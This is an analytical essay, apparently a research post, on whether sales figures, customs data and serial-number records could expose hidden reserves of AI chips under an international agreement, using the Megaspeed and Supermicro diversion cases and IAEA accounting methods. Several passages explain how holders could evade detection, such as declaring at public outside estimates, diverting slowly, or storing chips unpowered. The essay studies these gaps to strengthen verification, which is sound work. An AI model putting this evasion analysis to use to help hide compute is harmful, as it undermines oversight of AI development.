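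The regional tables would also have pointed to the wrong country. One of Megaspeed's suppliers is Aivres, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur. Nvidia would probably record a sale to Aivres under the United States, as it would a sale to Supermicro. Megaspeed is a Singapore company, but it may have barely appeared even in the old Singapore line. If Nvidia is right that nearly all the data-centre compute revenue it billed there was for American customers, the rest was about $0.1 billion in the quarter to July 2025, or about 2% of Megaspeed's total imports.

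Supermicro's own table lists sales by delivery country, so it was more likely to reveal the servers. If they went first to Thailand, for example, sales there might have risen noticeably. But Thailand has a national AI programme, and real data centres would have produced the same rise.

Capital spending figures would not have helped, because Megaspeed is a private company and doesn't publish them. Its imports were worth about 800 times its cash balance, which was a warning sign, but customers' deposits could explain the gap. Alibaba does publish accounts. Its subsidiary paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, but a prepayment for rented chips isn't capital spending and would not show whether the chips existed.

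The useful comparison was between the chips each company bought and the data centres it had. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of its disclosed sites. Epoch AI's figures for power use, 1,454 watts per Hopper and 2,080 per B200 including other equipment, give an idea of the capacity each buyer would have needed:

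| Buyer | Assumed chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | 85,000 Hoppers and 51,000 Blackwells | About 230 megawatts |
| Company-1 | 40,000 Hoppers and 40,000 Blackwells | About 140 megawatts |

CoreWeave, already a large neocloud, had 70 megawatts at the end of 2023. A company that needed twice as much should have been able to name its buildings and produce the leases and electricity contracts.

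This test also flags honest companies whose chips arrive before their buildings are ready, so a mismatch is a reason to inspect and not proof of diversion. The longer a mismatch lasts, the harder it is to explain by construction delays. The test requires a record of what each buyer received. Bloomberg could use customs data for Megaspeed because the chips crossed a border, but servers that a company buys and hides in the country where they were made leave no import record.

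On-site inspections can fail too, because people can deceive the inspectors. Fortune (2025) reported that by December 2024 Nvidia had asked Supermicro and Dell to check whether their customers in South-East Asia still had the servers they had bought. The $510 million of servers allegedly went to China the following spring.

Officials suspected Megaspeed early as well. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity, which it has not described. Megaspeed made most of its purchases later, in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for chip exports to South-East Asia was due to begin. An honest buyer would also have had reason to buy before then.

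## How large must a hidden reserve be before the accounts show it?

Company-1, the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case, allegedly lied about where its servers were going, but the sales to it were real. If prosecutors are right, most of $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China without making any published revenue figure wrong.

When a buyer diverts chips, no money is missing or invented, as it would be in an ordinary accounting fraud. The vendor receives the full price and reports it correctly, so the total that buyers paid Nvidia would match the total Nvidia received whether buyers had diverted no chips or 500,000. The gap appears only when someone compares a buyer's books with the chips in its buildings. Epoch AI quotes an account of a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check that the equipment was properly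 installed, something the payment could not have shown.

Revenue provides only an estimate of how many chips were sold, which must then be compared with declared holdings. A hidden reserve becomes visible when the declared total falls short of that estimate by more than the estimate's likely error.

### The traces that different reserves leave

If a listed company buys 100,000 chips and leaves them out of its declaration, it still records them as capital spending. At $43,500 each, the chips cost $4.35 billion, or about 2% of the $205 billion that Alphabet may spend in 2026. That share is small enough to pass as spending on buildings or memory.

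A private company that buys the chips may not publish its capex. Nvidia would include the sale in its revenue from customers other than hyperscalers, which was $47.5 billion last quarter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. The reserve would add to the worldwide unexplained difference, but the accounts would not show who held it.

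A state with its own chip maker can hide chips more easily. Chips it takes straight from the factory may never appear in published sales figures. If it doesn't declare them either, they are missing from both sales and declared holdings, and the difference between the two stays at zero. Outside estimates of production vary too much to expose this. For 2024, the Financial Times put output of Huawei's 910B chip at 200,000, while other estimates collected by Epoch AI were 400,000 to 450,000. For 2025, China could cite the US Commerce Department to support a declaration of 200,000 Huawei chips, or SemiAnalysis to support one of 800,000.

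The vendor could also keep the reserve itself. Its accounts would include the unsold chips in inventory, valued at production cost rather than sale price. A B200 costs an estimated $6,400 to make, so 100,000 of them would add $640 million to Nvidia's inventory, which grew by $8.1 billion in the latest quarter. Making them would still use advanced wafers, memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates how much of these Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consume, but its estimates would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to reveal 100,000 chips.

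This is much easier when a company publishes numbers of chips, as Cambricon does. Its annual report implies that it made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000, so roughly 14,000 must have come out of stock. In 2025 it made 10,237 more than it sold. An inspector could ask to see those 10,237 chips and any left from earlier years.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have a name for the difference between what the books say a plant should contain and what is there. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, calls it material unaccounted for (MUF) and calculates it like this:

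MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock the plant operator measures at the end. A plant that starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg, ships 450 kg and then measures 1,045 kg has a MUF of 5 kg. The unexplained difference in chips is calculated the same way, but for the whole world and with a starting stock of zero on the agreed date.

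Whether 5 kg is worrying depends on the plant. If it stores only countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, according to the IAEA's glossary, and any other value indicates a problem to investigate, which may be only a bookkeeping mistake. If the plant handles powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF, because every measurement has some error and processing material in bulk makes it harder to account for. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material.

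Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays from the truth through measurement error alone. The IAEA's glossary lists the errors it expects, as a percentage of the material. They date from the 1970s and reflect operating experience:

| Type of plant | Expected standard error |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
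| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% |
| Separate waste storage | 25% |

Chips can also be counted individually, but an inspector who estimates their number from revenue is in effect measuring a bulk material, and measuring it imprecisely. Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals run from the middle estimate divided by about 1.5 to the middle estimate multiplied by about 1.5. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is about 25%, as large as for measurements of nuclear waste.

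That figure is for one chip model in one quarter. For all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in 2024, it is between about 4.5% and 9%, depending on how much the errors in different quarters cancel out. The calculation below uses 5%, near the optimistic end of that range.

### The smallest reserve that would show

The unexplained difference is U = S − D − I − T − R: chips sold, minus those declared, in inventory, in transit, and retired or destroyed. Each term has its own standard error, written σ. If the errors are independent, their squares (the variances) add up:

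σ_U² = σ_S² + σ_D² + σ_I² + σ_T² + σ_R²

Suppose Nvidia has sold 5 million chips since the start date, which would take about seven months at the latest rate. A 5% standard error on that total is 250,000 chips. For now, suppose the other terms have no error, so σ_U is also 250,000.

Even if everyone is honest, U will come out somewhat above or below zero. It will exceed 411,000 chips (1.645 standard errors) only 5% of the time, so an inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would set the threshold there. The test is one-sided because only missing chips are suspicious.

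Now suppose that someone has hidden H chips. U then scatters around H instead of zero. For it to pass the alarm 95% of the time, H has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm:

H = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ_U = 3.29 × 250,000 = about 820,000 chips

Smaller reserves might still set off the alarm, but the odds are worse:

| Hidden chips | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 11% |
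| 250,000 | 26% |
| 411,000 | 50% |
| 600,000 | 77% |
| 820,000 | 95% |

A reserve of 100,000 chips hardly changes the odds. An alarm would be only about twice as likely as if nobody had hidden anything.

If all 820,000 chips were Blackwells, at 2.5 H100e each, they would amount to about 2 million H100e. If they were wired together and running, they could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10^24 operations in about eight minutes, or a limit of 10^26 in about 14 hours.

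The other terms raise the threshold further, though less than one might expect. Suppose the delay between sale and installation is uncertain by a week, or 158,000 chips, retirements by 25,000 chips and honest declarations by 10,000. The standard error rises from 250,000 to 297,000, and the threshold to about 980,000. Because the formula adds the squares of the errors, the largest error accounts for most of the total. Better records of scrapped chips would therefore hardly lower the threshold while the sales estimate is this uncertain.

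The threshold is much more sensitive to the accuracy of that estimate. Again leaving out the other terms:

| Standard error of the sales estimate | In chips | Smallest reserve detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as in uranium enrichment | 10,000 | 33,000 |
| 1%, as in plutonium reprocessing | 50,000 | 164,000 |
| 5% | 250,000 | 820,000 |
| 9% | 450,000 | 1.5 million |

A looser standard than 95% might be reasonable, since an alarm would lead to an inspection and not to sanctions. But even if an inspector accepted false alarms 20% of the time and an 80% chance of detecting a reserve, the reserve would have to be at least 1.68 standard errors, or about 420,000 chips.

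### One hyperscaler and one small cloud company

Checking a single company means looking for a smaller number of chips, but it adds another source of error. Suppose a hyperscaler bought 20% of the 5 million chips, or 1 million. An inspector has to estimate that share as well as the total. The two estimates of Microsoft's share that Epoch AI compared, 21% and 18%, differ by three percentage points. A standard error of two points on a 20% share therefore seems fair, and it amounts to 10% of the company's chips. Combined with the 5% error in total sales:

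√(5² + 10²) = 11.2%, or 112,000 chips

3.29 × 112,000 = about 368,000 chips

The company could hide more than a third of what it bought before the inspector could expect to notice. If the error in its share were three percentage points, it could hide just over half. Testing all five hyperscalers would also raise the risk of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, at least one honest company would come under suspicion 23% of the time.

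Records of individual chips change the result completely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a register with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of all AI chips in covered clusters. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's authority certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't write them off on its own.

Suppose a small cloud company has bought 20,000 chips, and the seller has given inspectors the serial numbers. The inspectors then don't have to estimate the number of chips from revenue and a guessed price. If clerical mistakes produce a standard error of 10 chips, the threshold is 33 chips. Even if 33 hidden chips were all Blackwells, they would need more than four months to reach the draft treaty's limit.

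If 33 chips were missing, inspectors who picked about 1,700 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. They would have to pick from the seller's list, because a company that had hidden chips would leave them off its own list.

Megaspeed illustrates the difference between checking worldwide totals and checking a single company. Nvidia listed 86,000 GPUs for Megaspeed, 50,000 fewer than the 136,000 the company had imported. That gap would go unnoticed in a check of worldwide sales of 5 million, where it is only one-fifth of a standard error. But when Megaspeed's imports are compared with Nvidia's list, the gap is about three standard errors, even if each count has a standard error of 10%, which is far too large to dismiss as noise.

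### Errors that repeat every quarter

An inspector who gets a doubtful result could wait and check again, much as the IAEA adds up material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods. If the errors are independent, the error in the total shrinks relative to total sales, but a price estimate that is wrong in one quarter will probably be wrong in the next.

The table below assumes sales of 1.25 million chips a quarter, with a random standard error of 10% in each quarter's figure. The last column adds a 5% standard error in the price, with the same error repeated every quarter.

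| Quarters | Chips sold | Threshold with random errors only | Threshold with a repeated price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 million | 411,000 (33% of sales) | 460,000 (37%) |
| 4 | 5 million | 820,000 (16%) | 1.16 million (23%) |
| 16 | 20 million | 1.64 million (8%) | 3.68 million (18%) |

If the errors are only random, the threshold eventually falls to a tiny share of sales, but the repeated price error keeps it at 16% or more, however long the inspector waits.

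The threshold in chips rises in both columns, so waiting helps detect a reserve only if its owner keeps taking a large enough share of sales every quarter. A reserve built once and then left alone becomes harder to see as sales accumulate. A reserve built slowly can also escape notice. Taking 50,000 chips a quarter for four years would produce a reserve of 800,000, which is 4% of sales and below the threshold even if the price is exactly right.

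Repeated errors are less of a problem in a nuclear plant. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* treats even measurement biases as random errors over long enough periods, which is reasonable if technicians regularly recalibrate their instruments against known standards. Analysts of Nvidia's sales have had only one comparable standard, the shipment figures Jensen Huang gave in late 2025.

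Epoch AI's model undercounted Blackwells by 460,000 compared with Huang's figures. If owners had hidden exactly that many and declared the rest, an inspector relying on the model would have found no discrepancy. By coincidence, the error is almost as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, which is 466,000, so an ordinary modelling error could have hidden two years of smuggling.

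The model's 300,000 surplus Hoppers offset much of this shortfall in chip numbers, but not in capacity. The missing Blackwells come to about 1.15 million H100e, so the model was still about 850,000 H100e short. That exceeds the 663,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved to China. Epoch AI decided not to resolve the discrepancy fully because the results were close enough. That is sensible for an organisation tracking AI progress, but an inspector would need to know the cause.

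A company could also exploit the error. Epoch AI publishes its estimates and its code, so the company can look up roughly how many chips outsiders think it has before it declares anything. If the estimate is too low, the company can declare that number and leave the rest of its chips undeclared. An inspector could keep a separate estimate secret, but much of the evidence behind it would still be public.

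### Would a large reserve show up anyway?

The accounts would reveal a large enough reserve. If someone hid 2 million of the 5 million chips, the difference would be eight standard errors, which no plausible mistake about prices would explain. The disagreement is about how large a reserve must be to show up in the accounts, and whether another method would find it first. Running 820,000 B300s would take about 1.85 gigawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e. An owner would have to spread the chips over at least 185 sites to stay below that limit. Satellites would therefore probably find a reserve of running chips long before the accounts revealed it. Chips stored in a warehouse would be much harder for satellites to find because they need no power or cooling.

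Building a reserve would push up Nvidia's sales, but they are already rising so fast that the increase would be hard to pick out. Buying 500,000 chips over a year at $43,500 each would add about $5.4 billion to revenue each quarter. Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter was about $59 billion higher than a year earlier, and an outsider can't know what it would have been without the extra orders.

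The threshold also rises as the market grows. If the percentage error stays the same, the smallest reserve that the accounts can reveal grows as fast as sales. At Epoch AI's growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, a threshold of 2 million H100e in one year would be about 5 million the next. A reserve of fixed size shrinks relative to everyone else's chips, so it matters somewhat less if the concern is who leads in AI. But if a treaty limits training to a fixed number of operations, the reserve could break that limit just as quickly as before.

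*Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres, and inspectors would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This estimate is compatible with the calculation above because those records are private and list actual deliveries. From public revenue alone, the threshold would be 16% of sales, about 11 times the 1.5% of chips that the project expects inspectors to miss.

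The project's estimate of what China could hide, quoted in a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is also far below that threshold. By that estimate, China could acquire 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before an agreement. The comment gives the median as 1.5 million H100e, which is so large because the scenario assumes far more chips than exist today. A sales estimate would need a standard error of about 0.4% to reveal even a 1.4% reserve. That is between the errors the IAEA expects at uranium and plutonium fuel plants.

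## Which further records would make the check work?

Nobody can estimate Nvidia's sales to within half a per cent if they have to guess its prices. But Nvidia and the firms further along the supply chain already keep most of the records an inspector would need, although those records are private.

### A list instead of a price

Suppose Nvidia sells one buyer $43.5 million worth of GB300s, and the buyer declares 950 chips. An outsider who knows only the revenue would use Epoch AI's price range of $38,000–49,000 per chip and estimate 888 to 1,145 chips. The declaration is inside that range, so it raises no suspicion.

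Now give the inspector Nvidia's list of serial numbers. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Record | Chips |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers shipped, including 10 free replacements | 1,010 |
| Declared by the buyer | 950 |
| Still at the server maker | 30 |
| Faulty and back at Nvidia | 10 |
| Missing | 20 |

The price no longer matters. The inspector also has 20 serial numbers to ask about, and if one of those chips turns up in another country, the list shows who bought it. Replacements are another reason to prefer the list, because Nvidia earns nothing from them. If a buyer kept 10 supposedly faulty chips as well as their replacements, an estimate based on revenue would miss the extra 10.

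The list has to show what each serial number refers to, because a server with eight GPUs can carry a single serial number on its casing. Someone could also move a label to an empty casing, so it would be safer to read the number electronically from the chip itself.

### Which record removes which error

Nvidia's list stops at the direct customer, so other firms' records have to cover the rest of the chain. The table uses the earlier case of 5 million chips sold, in which the check could reliably detect a hidden reserve only if it held at least about 980,000 chips. Each row adds one record to those above it. The remaining errors are invented figures of 5,000 chips each for sales and transit, and 2,000 each for retirements and declarations.

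| Record added | Who holds it | Error it reduces | Smallest reserve detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (public accounts only) | – | – | 980,000 |
| Sales by serial number | Chip makers | Price and mix of models | 530,000 |
| Onward sales and shipments | Server makers and resellers | Time between sale and installation | 92,000 |
| Proof of return or destruction | Chip makers and scrap firms | Retired and broken chips | 41,000 |
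| Asset registers and physical counts | Buyers and their auditors | Mistakes in declarations | 25,000 |

Nvidia's list alone would cut the threshold by less than half, because the inspector still wouldn't know how many chips were on their way to a data centre. After that, the server makers' records would make the biggest difference. They are harder to collect because there are many more server makers and resellers than chip makers, and some resellers have reason to lie. Comparing each seller's record with its customer's would catch a lie by one of them, but not a lie they had agreed on.

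An inspector with a buyer's fixed-asset register would no longer have to guess how much of the buyer's capital spending went on buildings. But the register may list a whole rack as one item, and it leaves out chips held for resale. A listed company that wanted to hide chips from inspectors would still have a good reason to keep them in its register, because their depreciation lowers its taxable profit. To remove them, it would have to deceive its auditors and the tax office too.

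Auditors check samples of a company's assets and attend stock counts, mainly to confirm that recorded assets exist. They spend less effort looking for unrecorded equipment. They also tolerate errors too small to matter to investors. If an auditor accepted a hypothetical error of $1 billion, the count could be wrong by about 23,000 chips at $43,500 each. The parties to an agreement could hire the same firms to count chips, with an error limit set in chips instead of dollars.

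### Production as an upper limit

A chip maker could leave chips off its own sales list. Foundry, packaging and memory records would help to expose this, because they show the maximum number of chips it could have had.

Suppose a foundry delivers 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 dies, and between 60% and 80% of the dies work. That gives 360,000 to 480,000 good dies, or 180,000 to 240,000 chips with two dies each. If each chip needs eight stacks of memory and the memory makers delivered 1.6 million stacks, the maximum falls to 200,000. The packaging firm's records might then show that it finished 195,000. If the chip maker lists 185,000 as sold and 5,000 as stock, it has 5,000 left to explain. (All these numbers are invented.)

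Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* is a rough public version of this check for 2024 and 2025. It starts from Epoch AI's own sales estimates, so it is much more useful for testing those estimates than for finding chips that a company made but never sold. According to Epoch AI, it also measures memory in dollars, which reintroduces uncertainty about prices. The manufacturers' own unit records would avoid both problems.

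### What the verification proposals add

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would add continuous on-site verification of every declared cluster to its chip register and sales records. If the treaty's authority couldn't tell whether a cluster was doing forbidden training, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA already supplements its nuclear inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. But cameras at declared sites can't find undeclared sites, so the on-site verification depends on the accounting.

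*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to run, so an owner can easily show that stored chips aren't running, for instance by stacking them on a table. A company waiting for electricity could let inspectors count its chips in the warehouse. An agreement could then require owners to declare chips on delivery, even if they haven't been installed.

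The same paper describes registries of chip use. In the simplest, a data-centre operator logs each job's size, project and model. The log could support a chip count, since 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and logged work plus idle time should equal that total. If the log showed more work than the declared chips could do, that would suggest undeclared chips. But the paper warns that an operator could probably fake the log or split one large job into several small ones. An operator with hidden chips would also be unlikely to log the work those chips did.

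Governments have very uneven access to these records. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, can use trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and checks on buyers abroad. It can also ask Nvidia for sales records, as it did for Megaspeed. China's government has no such access to Nvidia's records, and the US government has none to Huawei's. An international authority would need its own right to see both companies' records.

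### What customs records show

Customs records are the best existing way to check where chips end up without relying on how Nvidia classifies its customers. In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced the AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

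The method works because firms in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips have to cross a border before anyone can use them. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. If China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the capacity, its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere:

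(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) = 0.51

Nvidia's revenue gives a fairly similar picture. The revenue column below adds up its headquarters-based figures from February 2023 to July 2026:

| | Share of Nvidia's revenue, by customer's headquarters | Share of AI computing capacity, by location |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 72% |
| China | 12% | about 10% |
| Everywhere else | 23% | about 18% |

The higher American share in the customs data makes sense, because Nvidia's table counts many servers bound for American data centres under Taiwan. The match for China is mostly a coincidence. Nvidia's China line includes gaming cards and re-exported chips but no Huawei chips. The explorer includes Huawei's chips and is meant to leave out re-exported ones.

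China's share was smaller in Epoch AI's ownership data, at just over 5%, but at launch the data excluded smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled to the 1.12 million attributed to Chinese buyers would give 1.78 million, or about 9% of the world total. The customs data may include some of the smuggled chips, since smuggling them breaks American law but a Chinese importer has less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The gap Juniewicz found between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures fits this explanation, though the two shares also cover different periods.

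Customs records use broad categories, and shippers can lie about what they are sending. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses a code for processors and controllers as a proxy for AI chips. World imports under that code were worth $304 billion in 2023, while Nvidia's compute revenue for almost the same period was $38.9 billion. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysia announced it had intercepted $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components.

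Even perfect customs data would only test national totals, because chips that a company moved from a declared data centre in Texas to a secret one in Nevada would not cross a border.

### What American law requires so far

The United States has been adding reporting duties for chips, although it wants them to enforce export controls, not to limit stockpiles. A January rule in the Federal Register (2025) aimed to improve foundries' reporting on newer customers who might divert chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China possible, but capped a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half of its shipments to American customers. To apply that cap, the Bureau needs shipment figures by model and destination, which Nvidia doesn't publish. Epoch AI notes that exporters must also show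 that the sales won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. Showing this requires information about wafers, packaging and memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule of 19 November, waives its new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries when the chips are for companies with American headquarters or parents, provided that the Bureau receives certain reports. The exporter, or whoever passes the chips on, has to file them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These reports should help fill a gap in Nvidia's accounts, the chips that American companies buy and install in South-East Asia. How much they help depends on what they must contain, which the Bureau sets out in separate instructions that it warns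 may change.

The rule also covers renting. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. That would give the government information on the chips' users, who are not included in a count of owners.

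Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips. The draft allows verification by facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act may well be among them. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months but wouldn't by itself produce a count of chips.

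A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because networks cause delays, and a chip that is switched off won't reply at all.

These signals would be most useful together with a serial-number list. If 4.9 million of 5 million listed chips responded from the right places, inspectors could concentrate on the other 100,000. Without the list, they wouldn't know which chips had not responded.

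### Objections from companies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account is weaker evidence than a public demonstration.

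Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did, Tavenner reports. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement. Of the methods they reviewed, they judged only these two to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory software was among the methods that failed on security, so an owner's own electronic log shouldn't count as proof. The simulation didn't include serial-number lists, but these should be cheap for chip makers that already track their products for warranties.

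A full sales list would show Nvidia's rivals who its customers are and how many chips each one buys. But the inspector doesn't need the prices, which are probably the most sensitive part. Governments routinely handle confidential business data, and Nvidia already gives American officials some of these details in export filings.

Companies would object more strongly to an inspector from a rival country. They could scramble each serial number with a one-way mathematical function before handing over the list. Matching numbers produce matching codes, so the inspector could compare the seller's list with the owner's and ask to see only the entries that don't match. Serial numbers are short and follow patterns, so the companies would need to add a secret key to prevent someone from reversing the codes by trying every possibility. The inspector would still learn how many chips were on each list,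 but owners would have to reveal that anyway because an agreement would limit the number of chips.

A list of every site with AI chips would be valuable to spies and thieves, and to military planners in a war. The list would add little risk for the largest data centres, because satellites can already see them. For smaller sites and warehouses, the authority could record only the region and learn the address when it chose a site to inspect. Location software carries a different risk, because any new function in a chip gives hackers another target, whereas a serial-number list needs no change to the chip.

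### States that publish little

American pressure works on Nvidia, and to a large extent on TSMC and the three big memory makers, because they depend on American customers or technology. It works much less well on Huawei, whose output outsiders can estimate only very roughly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in their chart of the world's AI computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters.

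The missing Chinese data concern a fairly small part of the world's chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia sold about 2 million chips in its latest quarter, or roughly 5 million H100e. At that ratio, Huawei would make at most about 200,000 H100e a quarter. But if China hid a single quarter's output, it could use those chips to reach the draft treaty's training limit in under an hour and a half.

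As long as Huawei needs imported memory, records from the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would help to set an upper limit on how many chips it could have made. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The records would become less useful as China makes more of its own memory.

Beijing would have to agree before anyone could see Chinese factories' records, and it would surely want similar access from Washington, including to records of the chips that American military and intelligence agencies buy. Even then, a state that controls the factory, the buyer and the auditor can make their records match. Inspectors at the factories could count new chips themselves. For chips made before inspections began, they would have to rely on declarations and outside evidence about individual sites, such as Epoch AI's estimate that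 Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.
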